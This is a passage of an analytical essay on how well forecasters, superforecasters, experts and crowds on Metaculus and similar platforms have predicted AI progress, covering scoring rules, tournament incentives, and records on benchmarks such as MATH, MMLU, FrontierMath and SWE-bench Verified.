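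Giving recent forecasts more weight seems to matter more than the choice between a mean and a median. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compares several methods on 899 Metaculus questions. A plain mean had a Brier score of 0.138 and a plain median 0.134. Weighting the mean toward recent forecasts, as Metaculus does, improved its score to 0.122.

Giving more weight to people with good records has improved forecasts only slightly. The Metaculus Prediction, which adjusted and weighted users according to their past performance, had a Brier score of 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021, compared with 0.108 for the simpler Community Prediction. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. Keeping only the best forecasters seems to make forecasts worse. In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, which also uses Metaculus data, groups of the top 5 to 30 forecasters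 almost always did worse than the whole crowd. Skill is hard to measure from a limited number of settled questions, and errors cancel less in a small group. A commenter there argues that the comparison should be between five very good people at $200 an hour and 200 amateurs who will do it for very little. An agency with a fixed budget and a week to decide faces something like that choice, and an open crowd may not turn up in time.

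### What prizes do to an honest rule

Under proper scoring rules, forecasters get their best expected average score by reporting what they believe. Most tournaments instead reward people for finishing ahead of others, which can favor exaggeration. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one event and one prize. The first forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance and knows that the second will say 90%. If the first says 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they say 95%, they win if it does happen, which they think has an 80% chance. Exaggerating makes them four times as likely to win, by their own estimate, and adds only 0.0225 to their expected Brier penalty.

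People act on this incentive. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Exaggerating forecasts can improve a forecaster's chance of a top rank, but distorting any one question matters less when there are more questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster who knew the exact odds on five numeric questions and competed against 30 others for a place in the top three. The forecaster succeeded 13.46% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% after distorting one question and 17.3% after distorting two. With roughly ten questions, the incentive to distort one of them had mostly gone. Exaggeration still helped in a simulated tournament with ten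 yes-or-no questions, where the group most likely to reach the top five consisted of skilled forecasters who moved their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. The simulations don't measure how many real forecasters exaggerate.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They propose a lottery in which a better score raises a forecaster's chance of winning the prize. In the two-person example, the first forecaster would have a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly saying 80%, and a 49.4% chance by saying 95%. Honesty is again the best policy, but the winner is chosen almost at random. A second version holds a lottery for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster, but it assumes that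 forecasters learn nothing about one event from information about another. AI questions often violate that assumption, as the three on OpenAI's risk ratings did.

Metaculus now spreads its prize money more widely. It adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, gives nothing to those with a negative total, and divides the pool in proportion to the squares of the remaining totals. Totals of 300, 200 and 100 would split $10,000 into about $6,430, $2,860 and $710. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Without enough of them, squaring rewards gambling, since an even chance of 0 or 200 has an average square of 20,000, twice the square of a certain 100. Over many independent questions, good and bad luck tend to cancel, so gambling gives little advantage. Metaculus also gives less weight to closely linked questions.

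Exaggeration may not always damage the combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones, presumably because exaggeration works like extremizing. But they note that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages in practice and can make use of honest forecasts.

I think secrecy is a worse problem for policy than exaggeration. In a contest, telling others what you know helps them beat you. Sempere and Lawsen found that one of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus's leaderboard had commented on 60% of the questions they forecast, but none of the others had commented on more than 21%, and two had commented on less than 2%. One top-ten forecaster said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better for them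 not to share. Metaculus's $50,000 tournament on AI progress had so few forecasts in its first round that the organisers afterwards required at least three comments from each participant. An official who gets a forecast of 30% with no explanation can't tell whether it already accounts for something the ministry has just learned. Prizes for comments, like the $5,000 in the Labor Automation Tournament, are one response. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest paying a group for the accuracy of its joint forecast, so that its members gain by sharing what they know.

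### Paying for diligence

Metaculus's scores also depend on when people forecast. Every forecast counts for as long as it stands, and time without one scores zero. In an example from the site, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then predicts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. Someone who had predicted 80% from the start would have scored +68.

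Rewarding early and regularly updated forecasts makes sense because a forecast is more useful early, and an agency following a question wants a current number. But it also makes the final ranking depend on hours spent as well as judgement. In a tournament of 93 questions, a forecaster who averages +10 on 90 of them totals 900, and one who averages +30 on 20 of them totals 600. If prizes are proportional to the square of the total, the first gets 2.25 times as much money, though an agency looking for an adviser might well prefer the second. Bots gain most from this scoring because they can cover every question.

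Forecasters can also fake diligence by copying the Community Prediction, which is better than most of the individual forecasts behind it. Sempere and Lawsen say that one of them, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, believes a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying. Copied forecasts make the combined forecast slower to react to news, because they add weight to the old view and copiers seldom update them. To discourage copying, Metaculus can make the period when the Community Prediction is hidden count for half or all of a forecaster's coverage, which is the share of a question's duration for which they had an active forecast.

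Rewarding early forecasts can make a proper scoring rule improper. Sempere and Lawsen found this flaw on Good Judgment Open, which multiplied each Brier score by the share of the question's life the forecaster had covered. If a question settled early, the site measured that share only up to the settlement. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and settles as No. Someone who forecasts p for two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a penalty of 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p². This is lowest when p is about 74%, so the rule rewarded people for saying 74% when they believed 10%. Many AI questions are like this, because a company can announce a model on any day, while the question can settle as No only at the deadline. Good Judgment Inc, which runs the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the flaw and that its superforecasters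 used a separate platform with a proper rule. Metaculus avoids the problem by counting the time between an early settlement and the scheduled close as zero, but people who were right can then get disappointingly small scores.

A contest can avoid most of this by scoring a single snapshot of the forecasts, as Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus did in January for the prizes in their 2026 contest. Forecasters then gain nothing by checking the site daily, and all of them have had the chance to see the same news. Metaculus calls this a spot score and by default takes it when it reveals the Community Prediction, so forecasters have no time to copy that prediction. But a snapshot doesn't reward people for noticing in June that their January forecast has gone wrong. An agency choosing advisers would probably learn more from a snapshot, while one running an early-warning system needs people who keep updating.

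### Where scores give little feedback

None of these rules helps until a question resolves. Forecasters who entered the Labor Automation Tournament in 2026 will wait until 2036 for the last of its accuracy prizes. Questions on the arrival of AGI may take longer, and until they resolve, careful and careless forecasts both go unscored.

Questions about very unlikely events are a problem even when they settle on time. Suppose the true chance of some kind of AI accident is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. In a year without an accident, the second forecaster's log score is better by about 0.009. After 100 independent questions of this kind, there is still a 37% chance that no accident has happened and the forecaster who understated the risk tenfold is ahead. A single accident would put the forecaster who said 1% ahead, but it would be hard to find 100 independent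 questions about rare AI accidents. Metaculus also doesn't allow forecasts below one in 1,000, so someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 can't enter that.

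## How accurate have Metaculus's AI forecasts been?

Nearly all the published evidence on the accuracy of Metaculus's AI forecasts dates from 2021 to 2023, and most of the questions it covers resolved before ChatGPT came out or soon afterwards.

Charles Dillon made an early attempt to measure the accuracy of these forecasts in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), which drew on 259 AI questions, many of them still open. Dillon used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, because near the end the answer is often obvious and the forecast has already moved to 1% or 99%. Dillon found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred, but didn't consider it conclusive.

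### Were the forecasts "near chance"?

A sharper argument began in March 2023, when *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) reported that the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.126 across the whole site but 0.237 on questions categorized as "artificial intelligence". Predicting 50% every time scores 0.25, so Grilo, otherwise a fan of Metaculus, concluded that the AI forecasts were close to random. About 37% of the AI questions resolved Yes. A forecaster who knew only that figure in advance could have predicted 37% every time and scored 0.232, slightly better than the community.

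Metaculus soon replied with a larger sample of all 152 settled questions in four AI categories. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207, 17% below the score for always predicting 50%. Random probabilities would score 0.33 on average.

A Brier score of 0.207 is hard to interpret. Grilo's follow-up, *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* (2023), equates a nearly identical score of 0.210 with a forecaster who always gives 54.2% to the outcome that occurs. Grilo doubted that moving from 50% to 54.2% would usually change a decision. But no such forecaster could exist, because they would have to know which way to lean on every question. A more realistic equivalent is a forecaster who always gives 71% to the outcome they think more likely and is right 71% of the time, for an average score of 0.71 × 0.29² + 0.29 × 0.71², or about 0.206. Many officials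 would welcome 71% forecasts that reliable.

This more favorable interpretation assumes that the community was calibrated, which 64 questions can't establish. Metaculus ran a simulation in which each question resolved Yes with exactly the probability the community had given it. In that simulation, the community scored worse than its actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the actual score was about what its forecasts implied. Forecasters had mostly given cautious probabilities, which seems to have been right. Metaculus also argued that, because the data couldn't rule out perfect calibration, nobody could conclude that the forecasts were near chance. That doesn't follow, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be uninformative.

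Metaculus has better support for its claim that AI questions are probably harder than most. Grilo tested the simple method of using the share of earlier questions in the same categories that had resolved Yes as the forecast. This method scored 0.248 on AI questions, so the community did at least beat it.

The choice of questions greatly affected how accurate Metaculus looked on AI. Grilo's original category held 46 of the 64 yes-or-no questions, and by April 2023 the community's score on those 46 was 0.234. The average for all 64 was 0.210, so the other 18 must have averaged about 0.15, close to the average for the whole site. Most of those 18 carried a different label, such as "AI and Machine Learning", so whether Metaculus looked nearly useless or fairly good on AI depended partly on how the questions were tagged.

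The scores above are averages over each question's whole life, including the last days, when the news may already have revealed the answer. A policymaker needs to know how accurate the forecasts were well before then. The table gives Grilo's figures for the Community Prediction's Brier score at different times before settlement, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Time before settlement | All questions | "Artificial intelligence" category |
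|---|---|---|
| At settlement | 0.092 (1,710) | 0.198 (46) |
| One month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| Six months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| One year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |

In forecasts made a year ahead, the community did no better on AI than someone who always said 50%. This is the most damaging result in the dispute, but it rests on only 13 questions. With so few, changing one forecast from 10% to 90% for an event that doesn't happen raises the average score by 0.06. The Metaculus Prediction, since retired, scored 0.107 on the same questions. That would be excellent if it were reliable, but officials who visit the site now see only the community forecast, which has the weaker record.

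### The Open Philanthropy tournament

The community looked much better on the 88 questions about dates and amounts that Metaculus's reply also covered. Metaculus scored these by breaking each question, such as "How high will the top score be?", into many yes-or-no questions (will it be at most 50%, at most 51%, and so on) and averaging the Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecaster who spread their probability evenly over the permitted range. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, it found a less than 0.1% chance that the community would do as badly as the even spread.

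A few months later, a different scoring rule gave a much worse result. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, which Metaculus ran as a tournament with prizes. Of the 111 questions, 69 had settled by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed and found an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all settled questions of this type on the site. An even spread of probability scores zero. Prieto's scores appear to use base-2 logarithms, in which case the tournament forecasts typically put about 1.6 times as much probability around the true answer as an even spread would, compared with about 4.5 times for forecasts across the site.

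About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread. Even a perfect forecaster would not beat it every time. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice gives 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 less probability than an even spread over the eleven possible totals would. One of those six totals comes up a third of the time, so this forecaster beats the even spread on only two-thirds of rolls.

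The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 probably exaggerates how bad the AI forecasts were. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they settled, which is unusual on Metaculus, so the final forecasts were made further in advance. The scores also depend on the range the question writer allows. If the writer doubles the range and nobody changes their forecast, an even spread over the range becomes half as high, and every other forecast gains one point relative to it in base 2. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual or attracted less effort. Lack of effort is plausible, since this seems to be the tournament whose first round drew so few forecasts that the organisers began to require comments.

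Metaculus's two sets of numbers can both be right. The method in its reply gives credit for a near miss, while the log score depends only on how much probability the forecaster put at the true answer. A forecaster who concentrates probability in a narrow range just to one side of the true answer does well on the first and terribly on the second. One of Metaculus's researchers, discussing the reply with readers, said that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. Prieto also found overconfidence. When a forecast was too bullish, the true value was more likely to land below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, it would have landed between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

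Overall, the tournament forecasts leaned towards neither fast nor slow progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the stock market value of technology companies, but that error could be due to chance.

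Prieto doubts, with good reason, that these results show AI advancing faster than people expected on tests and slower in the world. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. Paper counts over six months may depend on when conference deadlines fall. Shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had also raised the price of graphics chips, which probably explains the largest errors in the forecasts of computing power. The benchmark result is the one most likely to reflect something real about AI. Metaculus took it seriously enough to open a question on whether its community would keep making the same mistake.

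Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell when questions had longer to run after closing, or that it rose with the number of forecasters. Both findings offer limited reassurance. The horizons compared were mostly under a year and around two years, and the estimated effect of time lay between −0.002 and +0.002 points per unit. If the unit was a day, as seems likely, accuracy could still have fallen by about 0.7 points over a year, which is as much as the average score. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, so the finding on crowd size doesn't show that a forecast from nine people is safe to use.

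Prieto compared the tournament with a smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020, which Metaculus had kept off its main site. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered its questions, 34 of which had resolved. On the 11 that asked for a number, the average log score was 1.766, far above the tournament's 0.701. Prieto found no bias in either direction, and only weak evidence on the 23 yes-or-no questions that forecasters had been too cautious.

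This comparison is weak evidence that an agency should pay for experts and skip the open tournament. The two groups answered different questions, at different times and with different ranges, and any of these differences can change a log score by a point. Eleven questions is also a very small sample. A fair test would ask both groups the same questions on the same day.

### The record since 2023

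Nobody, including Metaculus, seems to have published an accuracy figure for Metaculus's AI questions that settled in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The analyses Metaculus was promoting in spring 2026 are about bots, for example whether a bot's choice of search provider matters. The gap is strange because Metaculus gives so much of its attention to AI, and those three years produced far more AI news to forecast than the previous ten.

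Metaculus's forecasts appear to be accurate overall. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three language models with the Metaculus community and gives the community a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions, and 0.100 on a subset of 414. Neither figure is specific to AI, and in 2023 the community's AI score was far worse than its overall score. Brier scores also depend on when the forecasts are taken. In 2023, the same site-wide record had a score of 0.126 when averaged over each question's life and 0.092 at resolution.

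The nearest substitute for recent figures on the accuracy of Metaculus's AI forecasts is AI Digest's tournament, which was not on Metaculus. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, it collected forecasts from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that looked about a year ahead. Its forecasters did badly on company revenue and on OpenAI's biological risk rating, but Epoch AI found that they did much better on benchmarks.

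| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

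These are good forecasts. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% to about 41% in a year, and the median forecast was within a percentage point of the final score. Later entrants knew that o3 had scored 24%, but they still had to judge how much higher the next models would score.

The forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low because many forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which would invite scrutiny. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high at 88%, since all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but a February 2026 OpenAI audit found tests that reject correct answers in at least 59% of the 138 problems it checked, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. The forecasters may have overestimated how high scores on the benchmark could go, even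 if they were nearly right about how good AI would become at fixing bugs.

AI Digest's forecasters were less prone to underestimating benchmark scores than those in Prieto's results. They underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld, barely did so on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified. The tendency may have weakened because forecasters learned from the surprises of 2022 and 2023, or because AI Digest recruited people who already expected rapid progress. If the recruitment explains it, the result doesn't apply to Metaculus's crowd.

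### How much weight a one-year forecast can bear

Suppose a ministry would pay for a precaution if an AI event had a 40% chance of happening within a year, but not if it had a 30% chance. A Community Prediction of 40% can't settle whether to pay, because scores barely distinguish 40% forecasts from 30% ones. If events of this kind happen 40% of the time, a forecaster who always says 40% has a better expected Brier score than one who always says 30%, but only by 0.01 per question. It would take nearly 400 independent questions, compared with the 64 in the 2023 dispute, for that advantage to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

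The same forecast is more useful when it is far from the probability at which the decision would change. For example, the health agency considering stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders had forecasts of 30% and 40% that OpenAI would report a high risk rating. If the checks were worth their cost at any chance above 10%, either forecast would have justified them, and the agency could have ignored the difference. If they were worth it only above 60%, the agency would have rejected them on either forecast, and the event happened anyway. A year-ahead forecast on a yes-or-no AI question can therefore reasonably justify a cheap precaution, but it is a poor reason to rule out an expensive one.

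Policymakers can rely more on benchmark forecasts. On the four tests in the table that are scored in percentages, the median forecast was within 13 percentage points of the result three times and off by 20 once. A ministry could plan around the median and check that the plan still works if the score turns out 20 points higher. It would still have to work out what a given score means for hospitals or cyber defence, and the forecasters have shown much less skill at that kind of question.

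It isn't clear from the record whether forecasts of revenue, investment and other economic quantities tend to be too high or too low. Forecasters in the Open Philanthropy tournament guessed slightly too high on economic indicators, while AI Digest's forecasters expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned. A ministry would do better to look at the whole spread of a forecast than at its median, and to treat outcomes near the edges as more likely than the forecast implies, because Prieto found that answers fell there more often than predicted.

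## Do experts, superforecasters and the crowd misjudge AI in the same way?

If AI forecasts were always wrong in the same direction, a ministry could raise or lower them before using them. Many people think forecasters underestimate AI's performance on benchmarks and overestimate its effects on the economy and daily life. The evidence comes from a handful of exercises, each with a different kind of forecaster.

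### The shock of June 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best score on four AI benchmarks in June 2022 and in each of the next three years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had $5,000 in prizes. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the combined forecast.

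The errors on the other two benchmarks were smaller. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than forecast. Recognition of images altered to fool the system improved somewhat more slowly than forecast, so the forecasters were too optimistic about the only one of the four benchmarks that tested robustness.

Much of the error in the MATH forecast came from timing. A model called Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on the day the question settled. If they had come out a day later, on 1 July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

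Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's interface limited how widely they could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 40% chance that a wider curve would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but thought the MATH result would very likely have been off his chart anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, with no limits on the curve. The actual 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

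Steinhardt thinks most machine-learning researchers would probably have done even worse. The evidence is anecdotal because nobody had recorded their predictions. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected AI to score more than 50% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

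*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) scores the forecasts Steinhardt made in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were very similar but slightly more bullish, and he judged them slightly better than his own. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of news. Their MATH forecast was arguably the best of the three, because its range was narrow and contained the result, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range they had thought likely. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out publicly that combining two existing systems should give 74.2%.

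All of these forecasters had seen Minerva, so knowing about it doesn't explain why some did better. Metaculus let its users combine several curves, which makes it easier to allow for a sudden jump. One Hypermind forecaster thought that its traders were less well informed, and that the current scores shown on its charts pulled uninformed forecasters' answers down. Steinhardt had listed ways MATH scores might rise, such as larger models and better prompting, and guessed how many points each would add. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 18. He got most of the sources right but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He notes that the comparison covers only two questions.

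The same Hypermind forecaster had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Another reader objected that a forecasting contest should welcome inside knowledge, and a third replied that people who sign confidentiality agreements have to keep them. An open crowd forecasting a benchmark often lacks a fact that some experts already know but may not be free to use.

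### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a more direct comparison. The institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams, where the two groups tried to persuade each other. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

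By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred. The QuALITY benchmark tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
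|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. The four rows are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same improvement in language models drove all four results.

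Some of the superforecasters' error probably came from unfamiliarity with the field. In their first forecasts, made around the time Minerva came out, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had already reached 50%. They raised their forecasts in later rounds, but Steinhardt thinks the experts may have looked better at first because they had heard the news in time. One weakness of the experts' forecasts was that they left less room for a surprise than Steinhardt's did. Their median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, close to his 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%.

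Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, which weakens the case for a ministry to take its AI questions to AI experts. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

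In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which moved fast, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which didn't. The experts may have understood AI better, or specialists may just expect more from the technologies they work on. Four related AI results and two climate results aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

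The institute also compared the participants with two formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but the institute found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, and none that it beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change works well on such questions, but superforecasters may have done the same on AI benchmarks, where it worked poorly. The institute's sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the other groups, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

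### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's final forecasts date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) can show whether the same groups have learned since then. Its members receive a new set of questions every month, and the panel is due to run through 2028. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Not everyone answers each time, and the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

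For most questions, panelists forecast a quantity at several dates, such as the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. For others, they forecast the probability of an event or the year it will happen, and for a few, they predict how the panel itself will later vote. The misreported scenario question was of this last type. The institute sometimes starts with an open question, for example about the cognitive limits of AI, and turns the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next wave. Panelists also explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

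In those waves, the experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32 (7.8%), when about 5% would appear by chance. So economists on this panel are not noticeably more sceptical about AI than people who build it. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

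Few of the panel's questions have resolved. The institute doesn't seem to have published an overall accuracy score or a list of the panel's best AI forecasters, although it has said it looks forward to identifying them. In the results so far, the forecasts were mostly too low.

A survey that closed on 20 December 2025 asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, including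 two that no model had solved before, while the median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems.

The METR question of spring 2026 is a milder case. The median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year ranged from 3 hours (the public) to 3.5 hours (superforecasters). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record can't fall, so the public's median is already too low, and the other two groups' medians will be too if any model adds another half an hour by December. However, METR is running short of tasks long enough to test the newest models, so the final figure could stay low because METR can't measure a higher one.

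The panel's forecasts appear less accurate on FrontierMath. In 2025, only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, but the institute still has to decide whether scores on the corrected version count.

Answers to these questions also suggest that superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters also revised their views of AI's importance the most. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average forecast for 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point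 scale of how much a technology changes society, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

Superforecasters were even the most bullish group on AI's ability to do their own work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's February 2026 summary, their median forecast was that AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the summary differs greatly from the full report. By July, however, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably already matched them. If so, even the most bullish group may have underestimated AI's progress.

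### A crowd that already believed in fast progress

AI Digest's forecasters for 2025 predicted benchmark results more accurately than either the tournament's participants or the panel's experts. They were an unusual crowd, recruited mainly through X and the site's newsletter. Of these forecasters, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

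Their most accurate-looking result, on FrontierMath, was partly luck. Epoch AI reports that forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 had a median around 30 points too low, while those made afterwards had a median around 10 points too high. The combined figure was nearly perfect because the two groups' errors were in opposite directions.

The ranges people gave are more reassuring than the medians. Somewhat over a third of those who answered each quantitative question also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

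| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| AI company revenue | 57.7% |

On average, about 77% of the ranges contained the actual outcome, close to the 80% that good calibration would give. People who fill in an optional range are probably more careful than the rest, but their calibration was still much better than in Metaculus's 2019 tournament, where forecasters were overconfident. On revenue, however, more than two in five ranges missed.

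Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the rankings of the project's staff, some of whom wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and Thomas Larsen 16th. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th of the 138 people who forecast before o3, which is the fairer comparison. Lifland, also on the staff, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

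These placings are not good evidence that AI will soon transform everything. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than people who expected them by 2030, though the difference was well within what chance could produce. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor guide to when machines will do people's jobs, and a year of scores is not enough to resolve that disagreement.

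The organisers want people to have a shared, accurate picture of how AI progress compares with expectations, and to see who forecasts it well. They don't claim that the survey guides decisions directly. The 2026 survey, which closed on 25 January, again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds questions about uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do.

### Are benchmarks too low and real effects too high?

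The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sums up the common view by saying that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. The first half of the usual summary, that people underpredict benchmarks, fits the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 well, as well as the panel's results on programming and mathematics, but it fits 2025 less well. AI Digest's crowd overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. So did *AI 2027*, which predicted that the best score would reach 85% by the middle of the year. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra overestimated almost every benchmark in AI Digest's survey, except FrontierMath, where o3 arrived about a week after Cotra's forecast.

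People who follow AI closely were surprised by it in 2022 but had stopped underpredicting by 2025. The panel's experts come from a much wider range of fields, and many probably hadn't looked at LiveCodeBench Pro before the institute asked them about it. So whether forecasters overpredict or underpredict benchmark results seems to depend on who they are and how recently AI has surprised them.

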